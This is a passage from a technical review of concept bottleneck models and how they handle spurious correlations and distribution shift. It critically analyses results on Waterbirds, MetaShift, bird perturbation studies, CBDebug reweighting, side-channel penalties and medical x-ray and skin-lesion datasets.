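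the information that score $Z_j$ carries about the image X beyond the concept $C_j$. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to penalising the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, which is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Black-winged birds in forests and in coffee shops would then get nearly the same score.

The penalty would not fix the knee example, because it pulls the narrowing score towards the recorded narrowing label, which spurs still predict on 95% of the training x-rays. A CBM can therefore have little leakage and still predict a concept from the wrong evidence.

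Leakage also affects how much a person can improve predictions by correcting concepts after a shift. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) studies this situation. Suppose ten concept scores each change slightly with the background, and all ten changes contribute equally to the predicted label. Correcting one score removes a tenth of the background's influence. Correcting all ten removes it completely in an ordinary CBM. In a CEM, a correction only selects between two vectors that the network has computed from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". Both vectors can still carry information about the background, so the background can still affect the label even after someone corrects every concept.

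### Standard and bottleneck models on altered images

Changes to an image can also affect predictions when the training data contained no misleading cues. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a bottleneck makes a classifier more stable under such changes. They note that earlier studies of small changes designed to cause errors disagreed about whether bottlenecks helped or created new weaknesses.

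Zhang and colleagues compared a standard classifier with a CBM built on the same pretrained image network, ResNet-50. The test images came from a generator that turns a random code into a list of concepts and then draws a picture from them. For what they call geometric perturbations, they added noise to the code, which gradually altered the whole picture. For semantic perturbations, they switched some of the concepts before the generator drew the picture, which altered named attributes. They used only pictures on which the two models initially agreed, and counted how often each model changed its prediction after the perturbation.

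| Change to the bird picture | Standard model changed its prediction | CBM changed its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of size 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Noise of size 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| Noise of size 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| 1 of 15 concepts switched | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 5 of 15 concepts switched | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 of 15 concepts switched | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The CBM was slightly less stable at all nine levels tested. Only the difference with five switched concepts remained statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests. The tests compared the same two models on repeated samples of pictures, so they don't show how much retraining the models would change the result.

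The comparison gave different results on other tasks. On RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten easily distinguished classes, noise almost never changed either model's prediction. Zhang and colleagues then made the task harder by adding ten classes that resembled the original ones. With noise of size 0.3, the CBM changed its prediction 6.1% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the standard model. With DenseNet-161, a different image network, the CBM changed its prediction more often than the standard model, 10.0% of the time compared with 6.7%.

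Zhang and colleagues also searched for the most harmful changes to the bird pictures. The CBM was more robust than the standard model to harmful changes to the random code, but less robust to harmful concept switches. They conclude that a bottleneck changes what a model is sensitive to but doesn't make it more robust overall.

However, a changed prediction may be correct. A bird with ten of its 15 concepts switched may no longer look like the original species, and a model that ignored the picture and always gave the same answer would appear perfectly stable. The study also didn't include spurious correlations in training. Its CBMs were built on a pretrained, frozen image network, so concept labels couldn't influence which features the network learned. The results are evidence against a general claim that bottlenecks improve stability, but the study didn't test whether concept supervision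 reduces reliance on a misleading background.

### Evidence for possible repairs

Better training data, labels for individual images, or concepts tied to the right part of the image might prevent these failures and keep concept supervision from passing on spurious cues. The evidence is stronger for some of these remedies than for others.

The evidence is strongest for breaking the correlation in the training data. In the shape experiments, the network recognised the icosphere well as long as the icosphere and torus did not appear together too consistently. A dataset designer can collect more images that contain only one of two correlated concepts, or give existing images of this kind more weight in the loss.

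In the knee example, the two signs differ in 5% of x-rays, so those x-rays would need 19 times the weight of the others to balance the remaining 95%. Spurs would then carry no information about narrowing. But half of the total weight would rest on 5% of the x-rays, and the effective sample size, by the standard formula, would be only 19% of the original number of x-rays.

Heidemann and colleagues tried weighting the loss in this way and training a separate network for each concept. They describe the first results as promising. Weighting can't help when two concepts always agree, because there are no exceptions to weight. It also becomes difficult with many concepts. The 112 bird concepts form 6,216 pairs, but class-level labels provide only 200 combinations of concept values, one for each species, so in general no weighting of them can remove the correlation from every pair.

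The SUB benchmark included a CBM with a separate network for each concept. It detected the new attributes only 0.4% of the time and never predicted the replaced ones. Across all concepts on ordinary photographs, its accuracy was 79.4%, about what a model would get by always answering "absent". The model had apparently learned very little, so its failure is weak evidence about the approach.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes a method for separating correlated concepts after training. A concept can correspond to a direction in an ordinary network's internal features, and the method makes these directions closer to perpendicular. In tests on photographs of faces and on artificial birds, this made it easier to insert or remove one concept without affecting others. The tests did not use CBMs. The method also couldn't recover narrowing from a network that had only learned to detect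 spurs.

The evidence for labeling individual images is weaker. In the SUB results, switching the independent CBM from class-level to per-image labels reduced how often it reported the replaced attribute from 48% to 26%, but also reduced how often it detected the new attribute from 41% to 33%. Both changes could occur if the model just became more likely to answer "absent".

Averaging the accuracies for new and replaced attributes largely cancels that tendency, since a model that guesses at random averages 50% however often it answers "absent". By this measure, per-image labels raised the independent CBM from 46% to 53% and the joint CBM from 44% to 47%. The labels may have helped slightly, but both CBMs were still close to chance. The CEM reached 66% with class-level labels.

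The bird annotations are too inconsistent to test per-image labels fairly. For the 17 attributes in the test, Bader and colleagues found that only 57.5% of the per-image labels agreed with the class-level ones. Radiologists' scores for individual knees might work better, but there is no comparable test on knees with one sign changed.

Tying concepts to the right part of the image should at least weaken the influence of the background. Alshami and colleagues' masks improved accuracy on swapped scenes even without concept labels. Localisation is less likely to help with correlated features of the bird itself, since Saralajew and colleagues' small-patch networks still predicted many body concepts from the head. A patch can also contain two correlated concepts, such as the colours of the forehead and the crown. Bader and colleagues did not include patch-limited models in their comparison, so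 we don't know whether they would recognise a yellow crown on a blue jay.

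## Choosing, removing and re-fitting concepts under shift

A CBM can detect every concept correctly and still fail under shift if its concept list includes something irrelevant to the task, such as "water background" in a bird classifier. The Waterbirds dataset has two bird classes and two kinds of background, and most of its training photographs show the bird on its usual background. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) reports 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A label predictor that relied entirely on a perfect "water" score would classify about 95% of these photographs correctly and get all 240 exceptions wrong.

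### When a concept overlaps with the background

The obvious precaution is to leave such concepts off the list. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar offer a theorem about when this works. As in their first theorem, a concept c is a direction among CLIP's image features, and a confounder such as "outdoors" is one too. Their Theorem 2 considers a least-squares classifier that uses only the score for c, while the confounders $z_1,\dots,z_k$ influence both the image and the label:

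$$\|\mathrm{Bias}(\hat f_c\mid X)\|\ \propto\ \bigl\|(\langle c,z_1\rangle,\dots,\langle c,z_k\rangle)\bigr\|.$$

The bias grows with the overlap between the concept's direction, c, and the confounders' directions. It disappears if c is perpendicular to all of them.

The bias comes from leaving a variable out of a regression. Let C be the concept score and Z the confounder's score, and suppose that Y = βC + γZ plus noise in the training data. With plenty of data, a model fitted to C alone learns the slope

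$$\beta+\gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(C,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(C)}.$$

The second term is the bias. If the image features vary equally in every direction and both directions have length 1, the fraction equals the overlap ⟨c, z⟩. With γ = 0.5, an overlap of 0.6 makes the slope 0.3 too high, and an overlap of 0.1 makes it 0.05 too high. The extra slope improves predictions while the concept and the background occur together, but causes errors when they no longer do.

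The proof of this theorem depends on the condition about equal variation, which Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar don't state, and a spurious correlation violates it. If most of the dogs in the training set are outdoors, the scores for "floppy ears" and "outdoors" could have a correlation of 0.6 even though their directions are perpendicular. With equal variances, the slope is then 0.3 too high, although the theorem gives a bias of zero.

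Checking concepts one at a time can also miss combinations that encode the background. Suppose "outdoors" is the direction (1, 0) and two concepts have directions (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.995). Each has an overlap of only 0.1 with "outdoors", but their sum is (0.2, 0), so a label predictor that gives both a weight of 5 recovers the "outdoors" score exactly. A short list of concepts leaves less room for such combinations, which is another reason to prefer one when the background is misleading.

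### Cats and dogs without the scenery

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested the idea on MetaShift, a collection of everyday photographs sorted by context. The task was to tell cats from dogs when most of the training cats were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors. The training set always had 1,700 images, of which 0%, 1%, 7% or 13% were exceptions (outdoor cats and indoor dogs). GPT-4 proposed 25 concepts, such as "floppy ears" and "bushy tail", and the researchers checked by hand that the final list contained nothing about the surroundings.

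A linear classifier on the concept scores was more accurate than one on the full CLIP features, and its lead grew as the exceptions became rarer. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers also did better with concepts. The paper shows these gains only in plots.

The manual check gave the bottleneck information that the CLIP classifier lacked, namely that the surroundings don't matter. A fairer baseline would remove the "indoor" and "outdoor" directions from the CLIP features before fitting. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the gain came from excluding the surroundings rather than from using cat and dog concepts.

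It is also unclear how well the exclusion worked. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar report that their concepts' overlap with "indoor" and "outdoor" had an average norm of 0.80, which they call small compared with 1.65 for the overlap among concepts. If they scaled each overlap to lie between 0 and 1, the norm for two directions cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41. The 1.65 norm must then cover more than two directions, and including more directions makes a norm larger whatever the individual overlaps are.

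They also ran 12 tests with unfamiliar surroundings, using three pairs of classes and four training sets for each pair. The bottleneck scored higher in all 12, usually by more than 10 points and in the most extreme case by more than 50. But the test images for each pair show only one of the two classes: dogs with shelves, trucks with airplanes, or horses in barns. A classifier that always answered "dog" would score 100% on the dog images. Part of the gain could therefore come from answering "dog", "truck" or "horse" more often, whatever the image shows. Also testing on images of cats with shelves would have helped measure this effect for the first pair.

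A test with ten classes avoids this problem. After training on 750 images from CIFAR-10, the bottleneck correctly classified 78.8% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object, compared with 70.4% for the CLIP classifier. However, there were not many more training images than the 512 dimensions of the CLIP features. If the classifiers used plain least squares, as in the paper's other tests, label noise would add about 30 times as much error to a fit on 512 features as to a fit on 50 concepts. Some of the bottleneck's lead may therefore come from sample efficiency rather than robustness. Accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images would help to separate the two.

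### Deleting a concept from a finished model

A spurious concept often goes unnoticed until the model is already using it. The quickest repair is to set its contribution to zero. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Waterbirds. Its model takes concept scores from CLIP and sums one fitted curve per concept, whereas an ordinary linear CBM has one weight per concept. The model used about ten concepts per class. The researchers counted "duck-like body" and "gull-like body" among the bird concepts, and "harbor", "lake", "sea" and "tree" among the background concepts.

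The table shows accuracy for each group before and after three interventions.

| Group | Original | Background concepts deleted | Refitted on bird concepts | Refitted on background concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 58.0% | 97.7% | 68.1% | 47.6% |
| Waterbirds on land | 34.9% | 11.7% | 41.3% | 23.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 89.3% | 36.1% | 82.7% | 90.0% |

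Deleting the background concepts made the model predict "landbird" much more often, which raised accuracy for landbirds on water by almost 40 points but lowered it for waterbirds on water by 53.

A simple scoring rule can produce this pattern. Suppose a model adds 2 points for a duck-like body and 4 points for water, subtracts 3, and answers "waterbird" if the total is positive. On water, waterbirds score 3 and landbirds score 1, so the model calls them all waterbirds. On land, they score −1 and −3, so the model calls them all landbirds. If someone deletes the water concept, every bird gets its land score and is called a landbird, because the model still subtracts 3 even though water can no longer add 4.

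Refitting would change the amount subtracted to 1 and classify every bird correctly. In a real model, the weights on the bird concepts may also be too small, because the background already predicted most of the training labels.

Refitting on the bird concepts alone raised accuracy in both mismatched groups, by 10 and 6 points. A sparse linear CBM gained 13 points in each. Bénard and colleagues conclude that bird concepts are enough for robust classification under this shift, but their model still classified only 41.3% of waterbirds on land correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

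The refitted model also recognised waterbirds twice as often on water as on land, although it no longer used any concept named after a background. Landbirds showed the opposite pattern. The CLIP scores for phrases such as "duck-like body" probably rise when the picture contains water. This is the leakage described earlier, and deleting concepts by name cannot remove it.

The linear CBM's results after deletion are hard to believe. Bénard and colleagues report 100% accuracy for both groups where bird and background match and 0% for both groups where they don't, and they describe the model as a trivial predictor with no useful signal left. But a model that always gave the same answer would be right about all landbirds or all waterbirds, whatever the background. The reported pattern requires the model to identify the background perfectly, using information the researchers had just deleted, so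 the figures may belong to different groups.

In a second test, on a five-class MetaShift task, beds mostly appeared with cats in the training images and with dogs in the test images. When the researchers deleted the concept "cat" from a linear CBM, its accuracy on beds fell from 78% to zero, while their own model's accuracy fell only from 87% to 82%. Over six shifts of this kind, deleting the concept lowered average accuracy even on data where the concept was misleading, from 85.0% to 78.1% for the linear CBM and from 84.8% to 83.1% for their model.

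### From a list of suspects to weights on images

Refitting can reintroduce the correlation through related concepts, because the training data still contain it. Enouen and Galhotra let a text-based CBM refit after people had removed its background concepts, and it chose new ones from a large bank of phrases. After losing "beach", "sea" and "harbor", for example, the model added "water". On a task with indoor cats and outdoor dogs, it replaced "bookcase" with "bedroom".

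Their method, CBDebug, uses the removed concepts to change the training data before refitting. It has three stages.

1. **Label.** A person marks each suspect concept. The model's own scores for those concepts then serve as labels for every training image. If the person marks "sea" and "forest", each photograph gets a sea score and a forest score.
2. **Reweight.** The method makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels, so that they no longer go with the suspect scores. It then trains a classifier to tell the shuffled pairs from the real ones.
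3. **Augment.** The method mixes pictures of suspect concepts into images that fit the spurious pattern, without changing their class labels. For example, it may paste bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird at sea.

In the second stage, let v be an image's suspect scores, y its class, and η(y, v) the estimated probability that the pair comes from the shuffled copy. The image's weight is

$$u=\frac{\eta(y,v)}{1-\eta(y,v)}.$$

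For a perfect classifier, this weight equals p(y)p(v)/p(y, v). Pairs that occur less often than expected by chance, such as a waterbird on land, get a weight above 1. These weights would make the class and the suspect scores independent in the weighted data.

Enouen and Galhotra report the average weights for one of their participants on Waterbirds. The ideal weights in the table follow from the formula if v is the true background.

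| Group | Training photographs | Ideal weight | Average CBDebug weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Without weights, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds are on water. CBDebug's weights change these shares to about 61% and 12%, while ideal weights would make both 26%. They therefore weaken the correlation considerably but do not remove it. The third stage is meant to weaken it further without giving extreme weights to a few images.

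Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on two kinds of bottleneck that need no concept labels. PIP-Net learns typical image patches and uses them as concepts. Post-hoc CBM scores images against text phrases with CLIP. Six computer science graduate students acted as the domain experts and marked the concepts they considered spurious. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
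|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary refitting | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| Reweighting only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| Augmentation only | 75.5% | 55.6% | 25.9% | 86.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that penalises a patch-based model for responding to unwanted patches, made almost no difference here. Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly but made Post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this is because Post-hoc CBM used only 10 to 30 concepts and PIP-Net 100 to 200, so PIP-Net had more concepts left to use after deletion.

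CBDebug's largest gain, 26 points for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, is also the least certain. The standard deviation across the six sessions was 16 points, and reweighting alone did slightly better. The repaired model still classified only about half of its worst group correctly. PIP-Net gained only 7.5 points on Waterbirds, but with a standard deviation of 4 points.

Some methods try to reduce reliance on a spurious cue without human feedback. Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to images that a deliberately biased model gets wrong, reached 75.4% with PIP-Net on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. Using the students' feedback instead gave results about 4 points higher on Waterbirds and 1 point higher on MetaShift. Just Train Twice, which also uses no human feedback, did no better than the original model.

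The researchers also replaced the students with GPT-3.5-turbo, which judged each phrase from the text alone. With its feedback, CBDebug raised Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy to 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift. On a set of celebrity photographs where gender was correlated with hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Which version is better depends on how common the worst group will be when people use the model.

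### What people have to know

These methods require different kinds of knowledge. Standard reweighting by group requires a background label for every training image, or 4,795 labels for Waterbirds. Concept supervision with the 112 usual bird concepts would require about 537,000 labels if each image were labelled separately, or far fewer if the labels were assigned by species. CBDebug requires one yes-or-no judgement for each concept the model uses, which came to between 10 and 200 in these tests.

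Asking an expert to mark spurious concepts takes the least effort of these requests, but it works only if the spurious cue is among the model's concepts. If a scanner leaves a faint pattern in the image and no concept corresponds to it, a radiologist reading the list of concepts can't mark it. Group labels have the same limitation, since someone must first think to record the scanner. Concept labels don't require anyone to know about the cue, but they help only if the cue predicts the concepts less well than it predicts the task label.

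Judging a list of concepts is also difficult. When two students judged the same patch-based model, their average agreement was 98% on Waterbirds and 82% on MetaShift. For text concepts, it was only 51% and 45%. A word such as "porous" or "lacelike" gives little clue to what the model is responding to. CBDebug also treats a concept as spurious for every class or for none, although a concept such as "water" might be a legitimate clue for one class and misleading for another.

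### The side channel

Restricting a model to a strict list of trusted concepts protects it from spurious cues but also excludes any useful evidence missing from the list. In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues give the example of saber-sheath trachea, a narrowed windpipe. An x-ray model had learned to use it as a sign of a chronic lung disease, but most clinicians asked to list the relevant signs would leave it out. A side channel would let a CBM use such signs, but would also let it use spurious cues such as which scanner took the image.

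An invented example shows the difficulty. Let C be a known concept and U an unlisted but relevant sign, each with variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.6. The true label is Y = C + U. In the training data, a shortcut S, such as the scanner, always equals C. Any prediction of the form

$$\hat Y=(1-t)\,C+t\,S+U$$

then fits the training data perfectly, and the data give no reason to prefer t = 0. Suppose that training picks the smallest weights among equally good fits. The table shows what four kinds of model learn, and their mean squared errors before and after the shortcut becomes unrelated to everything else.

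| Model | Learned prediction | Error in training | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5C + 0.5S + U | 0 | 0.50 |
| CBM | 1.6C | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| CBM, then side channel for the remainder | 1.3C − 0.3S + U | 0 | 0.18 |
| Side channel with a penalty | C + U | 0 | 0 |

The CBM ignores the shortcut but can't use U, so it has the largest error in both conditions. The next model, the simpler of two methods that Wang and colleagues propose, fits a CBM first and then trains a side channel to predict the CBM's errors. In this example, the CBM gives C a weight of 1.6 because C partly stands in for U, and the side channel has to subtract 0.6C to correct this. Since C and S are identical in training, the side channel splits the correction between them. If U and S were uncorrelated, no correction would be needed and the method would ignore the shortcut, as Wang and colleagues prove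 for linear models.

Their second method trains both routes together and adds a penalty called EYE. With $\theta_c$ as the weights on known concepts and $\theta_x$ as those on the side channel, it is

$$J=\|\theta_x\|_1+\sqrt{\|\theta_x\|_1^2+\|\theta_c\|_2^2}.$$

The first norm adds up absolute values, and the second is Euclidean length. Side-channel weights appear in both terms, so they are penalised more than concept weights. In the example, J is 2.41 when all the weight that C and S share is on C, 3.08 when it is split evenly, and 4 when it is all on S. The penalty therefore favours the known concept. It also penalises the weight on U, but dropping U would make predictions worse, while dropping S would not.

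Too strong a penalty would remove U as well, so Wang and colleagues choose the largest penalty at which validation accuracy is not statistically worse than the standard model's. The validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data.

The method relies on two assumptions that nobody can check without knowing the shortcut. Changing the shortcut must not change the concept values, and the shortcut must add no information about the label once the concepts are known. If the scanner predicts the diagnosis better than the concepts do, a model that ignores it may perform worse on the validation data, in which case the selection rule weakens the penalty until the model can use the scanner. So the penalty can separate relevant signs from shortcuts only when the known concepts make the shortcuts redundant.

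Wang and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs, with image noise as the shortcut. They made the amount of noise depend on the bird's concepts, and so indirectly on its species. They had trained the concept predictor on photographs with random noise, so it could not pick up the shortcut.

| Model | Accuracy, noise tied to species | Accuracy, clean photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.7% | 55.8% |
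| CBM | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Side channel without penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| CBM, then side channel | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Side channel with EYE penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The CBM was 17 points more accurate than the standard model on clean photographs. Adding an unrestricted side channel reduced that advantage by about three points, while both proposed methods beat the CBM by about three points. The two methods kept their lead when the researchers trained the concept predictor on photographs where the noise partly tracked the species, and lost it only when the noise tracked the concepts completely. Both methods also did well after the researchers replaced many of the concepts with random numbers.

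It is easy to keep a concept predictor from using noise as a shortcut, because a researcher can add noise at random. Scanner differences are harder to keep out, because a hospital can't randomly reassign its old x-rays to other scanners. The bird results show that a penalised side channel can work when reliable concepts are available, but obtaining those concepts is the harder problem.

### Adapting after the data have changed

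All these repairs happen before deployment. Choi and colleagues instead adapt a trained CBM to its new setting, using unlabelled images from that setting and none of the original training data. Their method, CONDA, is meant for the bottlenecks that lost more accuracy than their underlying pretrained features when backgrounds changed.

CONDA first shifts the concept directions so that concept scores on the new images resemble those from training, which suits low-level changes such as blur. It then refits the label predictor, which suits changes in how often concepts occur together. Finally, it adds a few new directions for information that the original concepts miss. Because the new images have no labels, CONDA uses the pretrained model's predictions as labels. Choi and colleagues report that the method raised accuracy by up to 28%, bringing the bottlenecks to about the level of classifiers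 that use the features directly.

The labels CONDA takes from the pretrained model limit what it can repair. If that model classifies most waterbirds on land as landbirds, CONDA learns from those mistakes. The directions CONDA adds are also a small side channel, and their training does not distinguish a missing bird feature from a background.

The choice of concepts may also have contributed to the initial loss. Enouen and Galhotra point out that none of the concepts in Choi and colleagues' Waterbirds model distinguished waterbirds from landbirds well. A bottleneck with such concepts has little to use except the background, so its failure under shift is stronger evidence of a problem with the concept list than with bottlenecks in general. Enouen and Galhotra therefore added descriptions of beaks, wings and plumage to their own list.

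### Medical images

Medicine is a better source of trustworthy concepts than most fields because its textbooks already describe which signs matter. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024) uses this knowledge in a CBM called KnoBo. A language model generates the concepts from medical textbooks and research articles, and separate classifiers learn to recognise them. The paper tests KnoBo on chest x-rays and skin lesions, including datasets where an attribute such as sex or race correlated with the diagnosis in training. On these confounded datasets, KnoBo outperformed fine-tuned image networks by 32.4% on average.

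KnoBo's advantage on realistic images is large, but it may not come from the bottleneck alone. KnoBo's concept classifiers learned from additional medical images and reports, which the network trained only on the diagnoses did not have. A multitask model trained with the same concept data would be a fairer comparison.

Wang and colleagues ran a related test on detecting fluid in the lungs, using about 107,500 chest x-rays. They removed some patients from the training data so that being male had a correlation of 0.65 with the diagnosis. Instead of named concepts, they used 2,048 internal features from a network trained to recognise an enlarged heart, a related condition that had almost no correlation with sex in their data.

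They then varied the correlation between sex and diagnosis in the test data from −1 to 1. The model with the EYE penalty consistently did better than the alternatives. It beat the plain bottleneck by the most when the test data resembled the training data, and the other models by the most when the correlation reversed. But every model lost a good deal of accuracy when the correlation reversed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the second assumption, since sex carried information about the diagnosis that the heart features did not.

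Enouen and Galhotra's results for skin lesions are less encouraging. The images contained seven possible distractions, including rulers, hair and ink marks, and GPT-3.5-turbo again chose the concepts to remove. The researchers scored each model on how well it ranked malignant lesions above benign ones, with 50 being chance. CBDebug raised the score from 39.3 to 58.0, with a standard deviation of 11.6 across three runs. Under the shift, the original model tended to rank benign lesions above malignant ones, and the repaired model was only slightly better than chance.
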